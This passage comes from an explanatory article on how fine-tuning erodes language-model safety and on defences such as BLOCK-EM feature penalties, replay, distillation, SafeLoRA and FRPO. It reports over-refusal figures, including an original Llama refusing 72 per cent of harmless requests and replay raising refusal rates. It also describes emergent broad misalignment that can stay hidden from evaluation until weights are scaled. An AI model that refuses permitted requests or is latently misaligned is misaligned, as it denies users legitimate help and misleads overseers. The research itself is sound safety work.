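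A commenter on the post suggested why general misbehaviour fits medical data better than medical misbehaviour does. A narrowly misaligned model must first classify a question as medical, and the usual training loss heavily penalises occasional confident mistakes. Suppose a broadly misaligned model always gives the next token of bad advice a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 nats. A narrowly misaligned model gives that token 0.6 in 95 per cent of cases, but in the other 5 per cent it fails to classify the question as medical and gives the token 0.0001. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 0.57, but so is its average loss, at 0.95 nats. Another commenter doubted that models would misclassify medical questions so often, and nobody has yet measured whether they do.

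A weak KL penalty can also hide broad misalignment. Some models trained with a lower penalty gave no misaligned answers to the general questions until the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made to the models' weights. Fine-tuning had made these models broadly misaligned, but too weakly for it to show in their answers.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, place the limit on a few internal features instead. They compare the activations of a safe model and a misaligned copy, and look for features that cause misalignment when strengthened in the first and reduce it when reversed in the second. During fine-tuning, each feature $k$ that misalignment strengthens adds a penalty of

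$$\max\bigl(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\bigr)^2$$

where $z_k$ is the feature's current activation and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activation in the original model. Features that misalignment weakens get the opposite penalty. Drift in the safe direction costs nothing, and neither does drift in any other feature.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, limiting a few features found with bad financial advice reduced misalignment by an average of 93 per cent across six domains. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.1 per cent. But misalignment returned when training continued for much longer, apparently because the model had begun to use other features or layers. Limiting a few features leaves the model many other ways to produce the same behaviour, and the training data still reinforce that behaviour.

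### Matching the old model or teaching better answers

After choosing the prompts, a developer must decide how the model should respond to them. The sequential fine-tuning experiments by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used the same 500 safety prompts for supervised replay of suitable answers and for distillation from the original model. The table shows changes from the original model in percentage points. The harmless requests are ones that sound dangerous.

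| Training | Mistral: harmful responses | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful responses | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only | +17.5 | −9.1 | +32.5 | −61.3 |
| Tasks and supervised replay | −51.1 | +53.4 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| Tasks and distillation | −5.4 | +5.1 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Tasks and both | −45.0 | +47.5 | −4.4 | −0.1 |

On Mistral, both defences added about one point of unnecessary refusals for every point of harm they removed, but replay changed both much more. Distillation looks better when compared with training on the tasks alone. It prevented 22.9 points of harmful responses and added 14.2 points of unnecessary refusals, though it still kept most of the original model's harmful answers.

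Distillation suited Llama better because the original gave few harmful answers. On XSTest, another set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, replay raised Llama's refusal rate from 4.8 to 24.9 per cent, while distillation left it at 4.5 per cent. But distillation also preserved the original's faults. The original Llama refused 72 per cent of the harmless requests in the table, and the distilled model refused about as many.

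Changing the mix of prompts gives some control over this trade-off. Of the 500 prompts, 350 were harmful and 150 were harmless. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used equal numbers of each, Mistral's refusal rate on harmless requests was 11 to 15 points lower, and its rate of harmful responses was 1 to 6 points higher, in the two task orders they tested. Neither defence noticeably reduced performance on the new tasks, as one would expect, since the limits apply to other prompts.

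SafeLoRA, which does not use chosen prompts, was less reliable here too. On Llama, it cut harmful responses from 38.3 to 20.3 per cent, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 11.1 to 43.7 per cent. On Mistral, at the same setting, harmful responses rose slightly.

A developer could therefore train the new model to match the old one on prompts the old one handled well, and teach it new answers on the rest. Beacon followed this principle by applying an extra KL penalty only to benign prompts.

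### Safety training that prepares for later drift

All of these defences work only if whoever does the later training uses them. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) introduces Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), which instead changes the original safety training so that the model should stay safe under ordinary fine-tuning.

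Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the model before safety training, $\pi$ the safety-trained model, and $Q$ any model that later fine-tuning might produce. FRPO looks for the $\pi$ whose worst successor within a KL budget $\rho$ still earns a high safety reward:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,\pi)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_{Q}[r] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The trainer doesn't need to search for the worst $Q$. For a fixed budget, it gives extra weight to low-reward answers in proportion to $e^{-r/\lambda}$, where a smaller $\lambda$ corresponds to more drift. The first term then becomes, apart from a constant,

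$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[e^{-r/\lambda}\bigr]$$

Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.9, while another earns 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. Their average rewards are equal, so ordinary GRPO doesn't favour either. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the first model scores 0.9 under FRPO and the second only 0.45. A drift of about 2 nats could raise the second model's failures from 10 to 94 per cent, but reweighting the first model's answers can't lower its reward. For small drifts, FRPO's objective is roughly the average reward minus $\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(r)}$, so it favours a model that is consistently safe over one that is safe on average.

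The guarantee is weaker in practice than it appears from the formula. Sabbaghi and colleagues chose $\lambda$ using drift per token, which was 0.02 to 0.3 nats in most of the fine-tuning runs they measured. But the derivation uses drift over a whole answer. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token answer drifts by 10 nats, which is enough for even a very rare failure to become certain. The evidence for FRPO is therefore mainly experimental.

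Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B received safety training on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, using either GRPO or FRPO. They were then fine-tuned on Alpaca or GSM8K without any defence. GRPO models were slightly safer at the start, but FRPO models kept more of their refusals as drift increased. The same was true for Mistral across 48 sampled combinations of datasets, learning rates and training methods. Learning less doesn't explain the difference, since after training on GSM8K, Mistral solved 56.2 per cent of its problems with FRPO and 55.5 per cent with GRPO. A Llama model that had largely unlearned harmful answers resisted GSM8K training better, though not Alpaca training.

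FRPO can also protect skills unrelated to safety. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a model to solve 73 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, then fine-tuned it on programming. Accuracy in mathematics fell to 42.3 per cent after GRPO but only to 64.5 per cent after FRPO, and the final programming score was the same. The smallest $\lambda$ they tried was too cautious and kept mathematics accuracy at only 54.6 per cent.

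In the FRPO experiments, lowering $\beta$, the weight on the penalty for leaving $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, let the model drift further during safety training and made it safer after later fine-tuning. This held only among settings that preserved helpfulness and kept entropy roughly constant, so it doesn't show that unlimited drift would help. Within that range, a tight limit left FRPO too little room to find a model whose reward stayed high under further changes. The reference model at this stage also lacked strong safeguards, so staying close to it preserved little safety.
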